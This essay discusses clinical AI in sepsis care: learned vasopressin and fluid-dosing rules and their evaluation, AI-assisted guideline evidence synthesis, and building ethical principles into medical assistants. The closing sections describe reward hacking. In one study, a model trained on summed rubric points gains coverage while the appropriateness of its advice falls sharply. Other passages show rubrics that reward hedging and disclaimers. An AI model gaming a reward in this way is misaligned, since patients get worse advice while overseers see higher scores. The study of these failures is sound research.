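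Among the patients who received vasopressin early, 24 die (80 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.4). Among those who received it late or not at all, 36 die. The software would learn to start vasopressin early because early use would appear to prevent a third of deaths, even though it has no effect. A million similar records would produce the same error with a narrower confidence interval.

This could have happened in the vasopressin study. Murray and colleagues note that the data didn't include antibiotics or whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest that patients who received vasopressin early may have had more attentive care.

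The E-value measures how strong a hidden factor would need to be to explain a result. It was 1.46 for the vasopressin rule's association with lower mortality, which means that a factor linked to both following the rule and survival could explain the whole association if each link amounted to a 46% difference. By the same formula, links of about 27% would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Differences of that size between attentive and less attentive care seem quite possible.

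A high E-value doesn't rule out confounding either. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained software on the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to choose drugs that prevent clots. The resulting rule appeared to do better than physicians (p = 0.0002), with an E-value above 18. But the reward used in training depended on patients' disability after three months, which partly reflects the initial severity of the stroke. When Rhee instead compared each patient's outcome with the one predicted from their condition on arrival, about three-quarters of the advantage disappeared, and chance could explain the rest.

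Rhee works for a company and used only one registry, and the adjustment may have removed some real benefit. Still, the test takes few resources, and a medical body could reasonably ask any developer to run it.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known learned rule in intensive care is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It learned doses of fluid and vasopressor from 17,083 admissions to one US teaching hospital, with survival at 90 days as the reward. The developers then tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere. They estimated its value at 84.5 on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with 56.9 for clinicians. Patients whose doses matched its recommendations had the lowest mortality.

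If +100 means certain survival and −100 certain death, these scores correspond to death rates of roughly 8% and 22%, ignoring the discount on later rewards. Readers should have been suspicious of such a large improvement from changing the doses of two familiar treatments.

In 2019, Jeter and colleagues raised other objections. They reported that in most of their runs, a rule of giving no drugs outscored the clinicians. They also wanted the reward to account for short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure.

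Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug rule did well only because the evaluation kept the healthiest patients. They argued that this bias couldn't explain their own result, since the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also pointed out that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and far fewer patients. These are fair points, but if an evaluation can rank the no-drug rule above doctors' care, its other rankings are hard to trust.

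Their defence of the reward was stronger. They cited trials in which improving short-term measurements had led to worse survival, and said that doctors often give too much fluid to make these measurements look good. This is also an argument against the vasopressin reward, which gives points for such measurements. The disadvantage of rewarding only survival is that the software gets one signal at the end of a long series of decisions, which makes it hard to work out which of them mattered.

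The developers had also restricted the AI Clinician to choices that doctors made fairly often. In 513 of its 750 patient groups, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. This restriction excludes bizarre recommendations, but few patient records match the recommendations over a series of decisions. If 5% of doctors agree with the AI Clinician at each of three decisions, only 1 record in 8,000 matches all three.

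The records don't show how likely a doctor was to choose a different treatment, so researchers have to estimate that as well. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) used four models of clinicians' behaviour when it returned to the comparison between the AI Clinician and a no-drug rule.

Komorowski and colleagues never claimed that the system was ready for patients. In their reply, they described it as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly, and they called for prospective tests. Three of the system's developers had also helped write Gottesman and colleagues' warning about these methods.

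### The vasopressin study

The 2025 vasopressin study improved on this work by asking a narrower question, using hourly data and testing the rule in three datasets from 227 other hospitals. Importance weighting gave the rule a reward 31 points higher than clinicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). Patients whose care matched the rule also had about half the odds of needing a machine to do their kidneys' work, though they were no less likely to need a ventilator.

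Kalimouttou and colleagues also looked for associations that shouldn't exist. For example, they checked whether following the rule predicted if a death fell in an odd- or even-numbered hour. It didn't, which makes some errors in the analysis less likely, but a hidden difference in antibiotics could still go undetected.

Other checks were less reassuring. The 19% reduction in the odds of death was no longer statistically significant when the researchers divided time into two-hour blocks or weighted every component of the reward equally. It shrank to 9%, with an interval that included no effect, when they lowered the hourly discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. None of these alternatives is obviously wrong, so the result seems to depend on choices that other competent researchers might have made differently.

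Clinicians' treatment also had limited overlap with the rule's recommendations. In 2,362 patients, the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians gave it at some point, but they started it in the recommended hour in only 338 (14%). The Bottom Line adds that the study doesn't report how accurately its model predicted clinicians' choices, although the importance weights depend on those predictions.

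The size of the benefit is plausible but optimistic. If mortality were 40%, reducing the odds of death by 19% would lower it to about 35%, a relative risk of 0.88. This is near the favourable end of the range consistent with the pooled trials of vasopressin-type drugs. Those trials mostly tested whether to give the drug, and its timing could matter more. *The Eight Unanswered and Answered Questions about the Use of Vasopressors* describes a trial in which, among patients with less severe shock, 26.5% of those given vasopressin died, compared with 35.7% of those not given it. That is consistent with a rule that starts the drug early, but the difference in the drug's effect between patients with less and more severe shock could have been due to chance (p = 0.10).

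Kalimouttou and colleagues say randomised trials are needed before bedside use. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the researchers plan to try the model in real clinical settings before expanding nationally.

Researchers have already tested reinforcement learning prospectively in other areas. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite a clinical test of a system that advises people with diabetes who take several injections a day, and REINFORCE, a trial that used reinforcement learning to personalise messages about taking medicines. These systems can get useful feedback within days, and a badly chosen message does little harm, so success in these areas is weak evidence of how a rule for patients in shock would perform.

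### From a learned rule to a recommendation

A medical body could assess a rule in five steps, starting with a plausibility check. Clinicians and patients examine the reward used to train the rule, and clinicians review the rule's recommendations for the sickest patients and for those unlike any in the records. The developer should also retrain the rule with other reasonable rewards and different random starting points. If the recommendations stay broadly the same and clinicians can suggest why they might work, the rule is worth testing elsewhere. If the rule recommends leaving very sick patients untreated, it should not move on to the next step.

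Next, a separate team should try to replicate the result by applying the unchanged rule to records from hospitals with different habits. Ideally, those records would include information that the first study lacked, such as the time of the first antibiotic. For vasopressin, the other observational evidence is mixed. ICU Management & Practice (2025) describes an analysis in which starting within six hours was associated with 31% lower odds of death, but SCCM concluded from another analysis that the severity of shock matters more than any time cutoff. Agreement between such studies would be only modest support, because attentive teams may start vasopressin early at every hospital, which could bias all the studies in the same way. Replication is most persuasive when the benefit persists after researchers account for a factor that could have explained it.

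The third step compares the rule with current practice and with a simpler rule that doctors could remember. The developer should report the effective sample size, and Rhee suggests distrusting importance weights when that size is below 10% of the number of patients. In his own study, it was only 0.21%. If a simple threshold does as well as the learned rule, the medical body should probably prefer the threshold. Murray and colleagues proposed one such threshold, a norepinephrine dose of 0.25.

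The hospital can also run the learned rule on current patients, without showing clinicians its recommendations, to see whether the measurements it needs arrive in time. Some laboratory results that the AI Clinician used wouldn't have been available to doctors when they had to decide. A trial is justified only if the rule has a credible advantage, there is no sign of serious harm, and clinicians are uncertain whether it is better.

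A randomised trial deals with hidden confounding because chance decides whose doctors see the advice, so attentive teams are equally likely to be in either group. It should measure outcomes that matter to patients instead of the training reward, and count harms that the reward omitted, such as loss of blood flow to the fingers. It should also record how doctors respond, since they may follow the advice only partly. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) groups physicians by whether they choose the treatment mentioned in the advice, a neighbouring dose, or something else. The trial therefore tests the effect of offering the advice, which is what a hospital needs to know.

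If the trial shows a benefit, a guideline panel can make a conditional recommendation, which suits many patients but leaves room for other choices. The panel might suggest that hospitals use a named version of the rule to prompt a decision about vasopressin for adults with septic shock who already receive norepinephrine, provided the hospitals can supply the rule's input measurements every hour. The panel should probably wait for a second trial in different hospitals before making a strong recommendation.

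Some clinicians may reasonably object that panels often make weak recommendations without such trials, and that doctors have to make decisions about vasopressin now. A panel could respond by suggesting that doctors consider the drug earlier, while recommending the learned rule only for research. Doctors already use vasopressin and can weigh that suggestion for each patient, but if the panel endorsed the rule, it would be asking them to trust untested hourly instructions.

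### Whether trials are too slow

Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, argues that trials suit interventions that stay the same, while some clinical AI systems keep learning and change the practice around them. A trial result from last year's version may not apply to this year's. He proposes supplementing trials by tracking measures over time, including how well predictions match outcomes, how bad the worst errors are, and "regret", the total harm from choosing something other than the best action.

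The argument that trials are too slow has some merit when the effect is small. If the vasopressin rule reduces mortality from 40% to 35%, a trial needs about 3,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fifty hospitals that each enrol 30 patients a year could finish in two years. If the true reduction is only from 40% to 38%, the trial needs about 18,600 patients and would take those hospitals more than 12 years. Any product would have changed several times by then. But patient records are no help with such a small effect, because a slight difference in the antibiotics that patients received could easily produce or hide it.

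Monitoring can't fill this gap. Calculating regret requires knowing the best action in hindsight, and nobody knows that for vasopressin. A system can also predict deaths accurately while recommending a treatment that causes some of them.

*Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reviews software that predicts how a patient's condition would change under different treatments, which might be a faster way to test a treatment rule. The review found only 14 studies that met its strict definition, and most work in the field still relies on past records or hasn't reached patients. Even if a simulator accurately predicts the results of doctors' usual treatment, that doesn't show it can predict what would happen if they did something else. For example, the AI Clinician's model predicted a mortality of 22.47% under the doctors' usual treatment, almost exactly the actual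 22.5%, but this didn't test its predictions for other treatments.

The vasopressin rule is also locked, so its developer can keep it unchanged during a two-year trial. When developers change a rule, a medical body can ask what share of recommendations differ between the old and new versions for the same patients. If an update changes 1% of them and none involves a high-risk decision, the trial result probably still applies. If it changes 30%, the hospital has a new treatment rule and needs new evidence.

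For a system that learns continuously, researchers could run a trial of the whole updating procedure, including its limits on what may change. Some patients would receive advice from whichever version was current, while others received usual care. Randomisation could continue after the first result, so that each large update was also compared with usual care. The trial would show whether patients do better under a system that changes in this way, but not which version helped most. Its design would have to account for systems that retrain on outcomes their own advice has altered. A developer who says that its product changes too fast for a trial could still agree to one of this kind.

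## Using AI to produce guideline evidence and recommendations

A guideline panel deciding what to recommend about vasopressin may use AI to find the trials, grade them and draft the advice. An error at this stage can affect patients even at hospitals that have never bought a clinical AI system.

### From the question to the results

Most guidelines rest on systematic reviews, in which researchers set a question in advance, look for every study that answers it and combine the results. The question names the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes. A question about vasopressin might be whether starting it early in adults with septic shock, instead of waiting, changes how many die, need dialysis or lose blood flow to their fingers.

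AI tools can suggest a guideline's questions and outcomes. *GIN-McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence* (Marques-Cruz, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of ARIA, a guideline on allergic rhinitis, used them this way. Choosing questions and outcomes brings values into the guideline before anyone has read a study. If the list of outcomes leaves out blood flow to the fingers, nobody will extract data on it, and the drug will look better than it should. A model can usefully add to the list, but clinicians and patients should decide what stays on it.

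The next step is to screen the search results, which might be 10,000 records that include 40 relevant trials. Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, has an older machine-learning tool that separates randomised trials from other records. It missed 224 of 44,007 trials in Cochrane reviews (0.5%). Deciding whether a trial answers the panel's question is harder, and people make mistakes at it too. One person screening abstracts alone misses an estimated 13% of relevant studies, according to Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*. At that rate, the person would miss about five of the 40 trials.

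Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI as a second reviewer. If the person missed 13% of relevant trials, the AI missed 10%, and their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would miss 1.3%, or about half a trial on average. The real figure would probably be higher, because a badly written abstract can mislead both.

Reviewers then extract the results. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, cite research suggesting that about 15% of the items people extract contain errors, most of them minor. In a review of athletes' diets, *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes* (2026), the reviewers had Elicit, a commercial AI platform, draft the extractions and compared them with human ones. The two differed in about 0.9% of fields, spread over 3 of the 15 studies. The lower figure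 is reassuring, but a single error can still be serious, since a tool that swaps the deaths in the treated and untreated groups would make a helpful drug look harmful.

People checking the extractions can also disagree about which are wrong. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026), two people judged whether each item extracted by three language models was wrong. They agreed on 90% to 96% of background items, such as patients' ages, but on only 76% to 87% of outcome items. Outcomes matter most to a recommendation, and a single checker would have accepted some outcome items that another would have rejected.

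### Rating the evidence with GRADE

The reviewers next judge each trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or conduct distorted the result. The standard tool covers five areas, including how the trial assigned patients to treatments and whether the researchers reported only favourable results.

In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025), language models matched the overall verdicts of published Cochrane reviews 57.5% of the time when assessing the effect of being assigned a treatment, and 70% when assessing the effect of sticking to it. On selective reporting, the models agreed with Cochrane 73.8% of the time but with the study's own reviewers 93.8% of the time. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so the 20-point gap comes from differences between the two groups of human reviewers. *Using a Large Language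 Model (ChatGPT-4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (2025) likewise found that the model's overall agreement with humans was higher than that between some pairs of human reviewers, but clearly below the roughly 80% that the best pairs reach.

These figures describe old models. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) ran the tests in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* between December 2024 and February 2025 and published them in September 2026. Newer models may well do better, but a panel can't assume so for its own topic. It would be better to have two people assess a few dozen trials without AI, then check how often the current model agrees with them.

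Risk of bias feeds into GRADE, the system most panels use to rate how certain they can be about the evidence. GRADE gives each outcome a rating of high, moderate, low or very low across all the studies together. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- risk of bias
- results that differ unexplainedly between studies (inconsistency)
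- patients, treatments or outcomes that don't match the question (indirectness)
- too few data to pin down the effect (imprecision)
- signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished (publication bias)

Guideline developers can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely confounding would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

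The pooled vasopressin trials would start with a high rating. It could fall to moderate because the range of their estimate for deaths includes no effect, and then to low because most of the trials tested whether to give the drug rather than when. The California records would start at low and might drop to very low because of hidden confounding.

A language model can apply these steps, but some of them depend on values. Suppose the trials had shown that a drug prevents between 10 and 50 deaths per 1,000 patients. A panel that would give the drug to prevent 5 deaths per 1,000 needn't lower the rating for imprecision, because the whole range is above 5. A panel that would want at least 20, given the drug's harms and cost, should consider lowering it, because the true effect could fall on either side of 20. The two panels can reasonably rate the same data differently. If a model does the rating,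 somebody has to give it the threshold, or it will use one that nobody chose. A model's accuracy on risk of bias is also little evidence that it can do the whole rating, since risk of bias is only one of the five reasons to lower it.

### From evidence to a recommendation

The panel uses GRADE's Evidence-to-Decision framework to move from rating the certainty of the evidence to making a recommendation. It considers the size of the benefits and harms, how much patients value each, the cost, the effect on health inequalities, and whether the treatment is acceptable and feasible. It then makes either a conditional or a strong recommendation. A strong recommendation is one that nearly all informed patients would want to follow.

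AI tools now help with several of these inputs, but the results for cost evidence are discouraging so far. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality* (2025), a language model rated 110 economic studies against a 26-item checklist, and its ratings differed from human reviewers' in 25.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.07 to 0.43 across the items. It was higher when the researchers reduced the four-point scale to yes or no. The model never invented information, but its ratings of whether the information was good enough differed from the reviewers', which is harder to notice than a made-up reference.

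The last step is wording, which can easily hide a value choice. Suppose a model drafts the recommendation "Offer the drug to adults whose risk of stroke is 10% or more." This reads like a research finding, but by the formula for the treatment threshold, 10% is right only if the benefit of treating someone who needs the drug is nine times the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Trials can measure the risk of stroke and the rate of bleeding, but they can't determine that ratio. The model may have used 10% only because an older guideline did.

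A polished draft encourages panel members to edit the wording and leave the threshold unchanged, whereas a rough one would make them argue about what to say. To avoid this, each member could write down a threshold before seeing any draft. The panel could also ask the model for two recommendations from the same evidence, one for patients who most fear a stroke and one for patients who most fear bleeding. If both are convincing, the evidence alone doesn't settle which threshold to recommend.

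A panel can therefore delegate a task to AI if someone who doesn't know the panel's values could still show that the output is wrong. Subject to checks, AI can find trials, copy out death counts and do the statistics. It can also draft a summary of what the trials found. AI can produce a first draft of risk of bias and GRADE ratings, provided that people set the thresholds and review the reasons. The panel should choose the outcomes, weigh each benefit and harm, decide what cost is acceptable, and set the strength of the recommendation itself.

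Human panels also hide value choices in smooth prose, but readers can ask panel members why they chose 10%, check their financial interests and press for different members next time. AI may help expose these choices, since a panel could ask a model to list every value assumption in a draft, even a draft that people wrote.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for England's health service, is already working close to this line. *Governance and Safeguards to Evaluate Generative AI Tools at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, Merchant and colleagues) describes how it tests language models. The initial tests concern "Committee Discussion and Interpretation of the Evidence", which is nearly the same as the heading NICE's evidence reviews use for the account of why a committee decided as it did. If a tool drafts that account, it could supply a better reason than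 the one the committee had, and readers would then be judging an argument the committee never made. Slides from NICE (2026) also list "committee simulation modelling" as a possible future use. Because models gave such uniform answers to the dilemmas that divided physicians, a simulated committee might well show more agreement than a real one. NICE accepts that its guidance involves social value judgements, and is asking members of the public what part AI should play in its work.

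Using AI at the publication stage carries a smaller risk. Guideline developers use it to write plain-language summaries and to adapt recommendations for different readers, and a summary can easily turn "we suggest considering" into "you should have". A panel member should check that each version keeps the strength of the original recommendation as well as the facts.

### What guideline bodies require

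The Guidelines International Network (GIN), an association of guideline developers, has adopted eight principles: transparency, preplanning, additionality, credibility, ethics, accountability, compliance and evaluation. Additionality means that AI should bring some gain over working without it. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2025) set out the principles in *Guidelines International Network*, without detailed instructions for particular tools. The checklist from Marques-Cruz and colleagues turns the principles into 49 items for the steps of making a guideline.

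Flemyng and colleagues wrote the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, four organisations that publish evidence reviews. It supports a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), which divides duties among reviewers, publishers, toolmakers and others. Toolmakers, for instance, should publish test results and their tools' limitations. The third set is NICE's *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024), for organisations that submit evidence to NICE.

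| | Marques-Cruz and colleagues, for GIN | Flemyng and colleagues, for Cochrane and partners | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Guideline developers | Authors of evidence reviews | Companies and groups submitting evidence |
| Disclosure | Document AI's part in each step, including which parts of a GRADE rating it assessed | Declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, with its version, date, purpose and limitations | Declare the use, the reason for the method, the human input and the risks |
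| Validation | Describe how people checked the output, with error rates "if assessed" | Show that the tool is sound and suits this review, with a pilot if necessary | Validate technically and externally, and check estimates of treatment effects against other methods |
| Responsibility | People direct the AI and answer for how they use its output | Authors answer for the whole review, including the decision to use AI | The submitting organisation answers for the content, and AI must not replace people |

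If a reviewer accepts a model's GRADE rating unchanged, the joint position requires the reviewer to disclose this, because the model suggested a judgement. GIN's checklist also includes a question about how the panel validated the rating. NICE's statement would apply if a company submitted the rating, but it doesn't cover NICE's own staff. They have the internal testing guide, which describes how to move a tool from an early trial to shadow testing on real NICE work, with measures of success set in advance.

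None of these documents sets a minimum accuracy. A panel could disclose that its tool agrees with experts 60% of the time and still comply, if it argued that this was adequate. There is good reason not to set the same minimum for every task, since missing a relevant trial is worse than keeping an irrelevant one, but a panel should at least set its own minimum before it sees the results. According to *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* (2026), NICE and its German and European counterparts had yet to make formal recommendations on using AI to extract data or assess risk of bias, where errors matter more than in screening.

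Compliance may also be patchy. A member of ARIA's steering group later applied GIN's checklist to the guideline, and found that the guideline met 14 items and failed 11, while another 18 didn't apply. For example, the developers hadn't considered conflicts of interest over AI tools. These conflicts are common in a small field. Two of the checklist's authors disclose that they work for and own shares in Evidence Prime, a company that sells software for producing guidelines.

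### Guidelines that update continuously

A systematic review often takes more than a year, so some of its evidence may be out of date by the time the review is published. In a living guideline, researchers look for new studies continuously and the panel revises its advice as they find them. AI could make this affordable. NICE's *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation* sets a goal of halving the staff time for each piece of guidance by 2030.

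Slow reviews and guidelines also carry risks. FHI 360's *Why we need to explore the use of AI in evidence synthesis* quotes James Thomas, an editor of Cochrane's handbook, who warned in 2024 that decision-makers may turn to weaker AI-generated reviews because those are available in time. Similarly, a doctor treating a patient in shock may be more tempted by a chatbot's immediate answer about vasopressin than by an official guideline that is four years old.

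Frequent updates increase the risk of false positives. If a panel tests the accumulated trial data at the usual 5% level at each of ten evenly spaced updates, a useless drug has about a 19% chance of looking effective at least once. Reviewers can correct for this, but only if they plan the updates in advance. Frequent changes also burden hospitals, which have to rewrite protocols and retrain staff, and some would end up following outdated advice. The staff time saved could also come from less thorough checking. A person who used to check 300 extracted items a day and now has to check 3,000 can't check them properly but is still accountable for them.

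AI may not speed up the slowest part either. *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (2026) found that researchers mainly use these tools to extract data and assess bias, and seldom to update publications. A panel still has to meet, hear from patients and agree. It is probably best to update the evidence summary continuously but reopen the recommendation only when something important changes. If a panel wants at least 20 fewer deaths per 1,000, a new trial that lowers the estimated reduction from 30 to 15 might justify reopening the recommendation, while one that lowers it from 30 to 28 could wait.

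In its CESAR study, Cochrane plans to compare AI tools with traditional methods in about 15 review updates. The study borrows the design of an adaptive platform trial, in which several treatments share one comparison group and researchers can add or drop treatments along the way. This design suits tools that change every few months, because researchers can add a new one without restarting the study. The results should help with a problem that Tahmasebi and colleagues describe. In a 2022 survey, 89% of reviewers and guideline developers had used an automation tool, but many had given tools up, most often because they didn't know enough about how well the tools worked.

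### How AI-drafted guidance can confirm itself

Suppose a model drafts a recommendation to start vasopressin early, and a panel adopts it with light editing. The guideline goes online, and hospitals, textbooks and other panels repeat it. Developers train the next model on these copies, and physicians who write a test for that model use the guideline to decide what a good answer contains. The model recommends early vasopressin and scores well, so the next panel trusts it to draft the update. The recommendation now seems to have the support of a guideline, a model and a benchmark, though there is no new evidence from patients. Patient records can add to this apparent support, because doctors who follow the guideline create records in which early vasopressin is normal practice.

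This full cycle is a prediction, but parts of it already exist. NICE is making its guidance machine-readable and plans "content partnerships" to make use of it. *Beyond human gold standards* (2025) proposes using agreement among several language models to improve the human answers that serve as a benchmark, with people re-examining the cases where they and the models differ. This is a sensible way to catch human slips, but if the models learned the same mistake from the same text, correct human answers would be flagged for review. The method would also miss any error that people and models share.

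GIN's checklist for using AI to make guidelines was itself partly drafted by AI. Marques-Cruz and colleagues began by asking ChatGPT for items and got 149. They discarded 117, mostly because these had nothing to do with using AI to make guidelines. The remaining 32, 19 of them modified, became part of the final 49-item checklist. This seems harmless, largely because the developers published the count at each stage and anyone can see what people changed.

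Models ought to learn from guidelines, and a chatbot that ignored them would be dangerous. The trouble is that a model's agreement with a guideline is no longer independent evidence if a model helped to write it. To tell the difference, someone would need these records:

- the AI's first draft of each recommendation beside the final wording, with the model's name, version, date and prompt
- the panel members' own judgements from before they saw the draft
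- the trials and the value judgements behind each recommendation
- the date of publication and a list of the developers licensed to use the text, to compare with the dates of later models' training data
- the source of the correct answer to each benchmark question, and whether AI helped to write or revise it

NICE already requires anyone who wants to use its content for AI to seek approval and a licence, which could supply part of the fourth record. The first record is harder to keep with commercial platforms. The reviewers of athletes' diets disclosed their use of Elicit in detail, but they couldn't name the model used for each task because the platform chose it. A panel should ask for a log of the models used for each task before it buys a tool.

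With these records, the owner of a benchmark could score a model separately on questions whose answers come from AI-drafted guidance and on questions whose answers come from trials published after the model's training ended. If the model scored 95% on the first group and 70% on the second, the higher score might mostly reflect repetition. The second group could also be harder, so clinicians should answer both groups too. If clinicians score about the same on both, difficulty is unlikely to explain the model's drop.

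## Building the principles in and checking that the system follows them

A guideline takes effect when a doctor reads it and decides to follow it, but a principle written for an AI system, such as the hospital's principle on repeated reassurance, has no effect until somebody builds it into the system. There are several ways to do this, and some make the system's behaviour match the text more reliably than others.

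### How a written principle reaches behaviour

The quickest way to build in a principle is for the hospital to put its text at the start of every conversation, so the model processes it before the patient's first message. This needs no training, and the hospital can change the text in a minute.

Fine-tuning takes longer. Clinicians write or correct perhaps a few thousand conversations in which an assistant treats worried patients as the principle requires, and the developer trains the model to imitate the assistant's replies. The model also learns accidental patterns in the examples. If every patient in the examples who nearly faints is elderly, the model may be slow to send a 25-year-old who nearly faints to hospital.

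In constitutional training, the model drafts a reply, criticises the draft against the constitution and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten replies. A judging model, instead of human raters, then picks the reply in each pair that fits the constitution better.

Developers can also turn the principle into a rubric, have a judging model score each reply, and use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

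External rules leave the model as it is. Separate software checks each output before it reaches the patient or the medical record. If the output breaks a rule, the software blocks it or passes it to a person.

A hospital can often write run-time instructions and external rules itself. The other methods require access to the model's training, so a hospital that wants the model trained to follow its constitution has to negotiate for that before it buys.

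### Where a stand-in can replace the value

The value behind the reassurance principle is that the woman with palpitations should live more easily with her worry over the coming months. Nobody can measure that during training, so each step of constitutional training relies on something easier to measure:

1. The drafters put the value into words. Their text mostly describes good replies, since a model can't observe an outcome three months away.
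2. A judging model reads two replies and picks the one that fits the text better. It has to go by signs in the wording, such as a sentence that acknowledges her worry.
3. To apply these judgements at scale, the developer trains a reward model, which gives any reply a number that predicts what the judging model would prefer.
4. Training changes the assistant until its replies get high numbers.

By the end, the assistant might score highly by acknowledging the worry, mentioning the breathing exercise and then telling her again that her heart is fine.

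Suppose the judging model picks the reply that clinicians would prefer in 85% of pairs, and the reward model reproduces the judging model's choice in 85% of pairs. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reward model matches clinicians' preferences in about 75% of pairs (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). Random mistakes mostly slow training, but consistent ones, such as a preference for longer replies, are more dangerous because the assistant can learn to exploit them. Williams and colleagues worry particularly about consistent mistakes caused by commercial pressure to keep users engaged. If that pressure also shaped the judging model, then "alignment is effectively supervising itself".

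*Rubricon* (2026) gives an example of a stand-in. It compares scoring criteria written by a model with a rubric written by physicians. On the physicians' rubric, an answer from GPT-5.2 scored well above one from Gemini 3 Flash. But some of the generated criteria favoured Gemini's answer because it contained an explicit disclaimer, even though GPT-5.2's answer gave concrete advice about seeking professional care. This kind of fault can sometimes be fixed. In another example, removing criteria that rewarded hedging raised the correlation with the physicians' rubric from 0.42 to 0.925 across eight answers.

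Judging models do fairly well when the criteria are specific to the case. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, the best judging model reached a kappa of 0.70 against physicians' consensus verdicts, while individual physicians reached only 0.51 with one another. The comparison slightly favors the model, because consensus verdicts contain fewer mistakes than individual ones. *MedRealMM* (2026) also found that judging models agreed with a panel of physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a judging model the developers built for the purpose matched physicians better than GPT-5.1 did.

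They do much worse on broader judgements. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether models could separate complete medical answers from incomplete ones as clinicians do. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.49 and 0.66. Adding examples to the instructions made the models call more answers incomplete, but didn't make them better at identifying which ones were.

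A judging model can also be useless despite high overall agreement with physicians. *MAM-AI* (2026) compared judging models with 6,853 labels from physicians, 77% of which marked an answer as meeting the criterion. A model that marked every answer as "met" would match 77% of the labels without catching a single failure. Developers should therefore report how many of the failures identified by physicians the model also caught.

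### What instructions and constitutional training achieve

*MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested giving models a constitution, meaning a text of ethical principles, as instructions at run time. Ten open models answered 400 clinical dilemmas with no constitution, with the AMA's principles of medical ethics, with WHO's guidance on AI for health, or with a short text based on "first, do no harm". Nine other models scored each reply from 0 to 2 on twelve criteria. The average score was 1.66 without a constitution, 1.72 with the AMA text, 1.73 with the WHO text and 1.65 with the short one.

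The WHO text worked best for eight of the ten models, but it lowered the score of one, Llama-3-8B, from 1.57 to 1.25. A hospital therefore can't assume that a text that suits one model will suit another. It can check with a small trial, since testing on 30 dilemmas led to the same choice of text as testing on the full 400 about 90% of the time.

Even the gains may be partly superficial. One criterion rewards attention to vulnerable groups and access to care, which the WHO text stresses, so a model could score higher by repeating those themes without changing its advice. Similarly, Basu's models acknowledged a patient's wishes but hardly changed the treatment they recommended.

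In *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether specific principles work better than general ones in mental health. They applied constitutional training to a very small model (Llama 3.2, with one billion parameters), using either four general principles or four specific ones. One general principle was "Ensure access to critical resources", and the specific version named the US suicide helpline. Trained evaluators then scored replies to 100 questions against five guidelines, for a maximum of 50 points.

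| Model | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.74 |
| Trained on general principles | 18.29 |
| Trained on two general and two specific principles | 19.45 |
| Untrained, three times larger | 19.92 |
| Trained on four specific principles | 24.08 |

The wording of the principles clearly mattered here. But one of the five guidelines was about providing resources in a crisis, so the principle that named the helpline nearly gave the model the evaluators' criterion. The best model also scored only 2.69 out of 10 for responding consistently in critical situations. Current commercial models would start much higher and might gain less. The experiment gives some support to using specific principles, but a hospital would want to see the result repeated on the kind of model it might buy.

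### When rubric scores become the reward

When a rubric adds up points, a reply that omits the most important advice can outscore one that gives it. The rubric for the man with a sudden headache who takes a blood thinner gave 10 points for sending him to emergency care. Suppose it also gave 2 points each for advice on rest, fluids, caffeine, sleep, screen time and keeping a headache diary. A reply that covers all six but never mentions emergency care would earn 12 points, while one that only tells him to go to hospital now would earn 10.

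*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a model learned to exploit this. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical criteria whose points they added up. They then measured coverage (the score on HealthBench's criteria for each case) and appropriateness (the score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training).

| Version | Coverage | Appropriateness |
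|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum of the points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with a tighter limit on length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that count only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a failure that cancels it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

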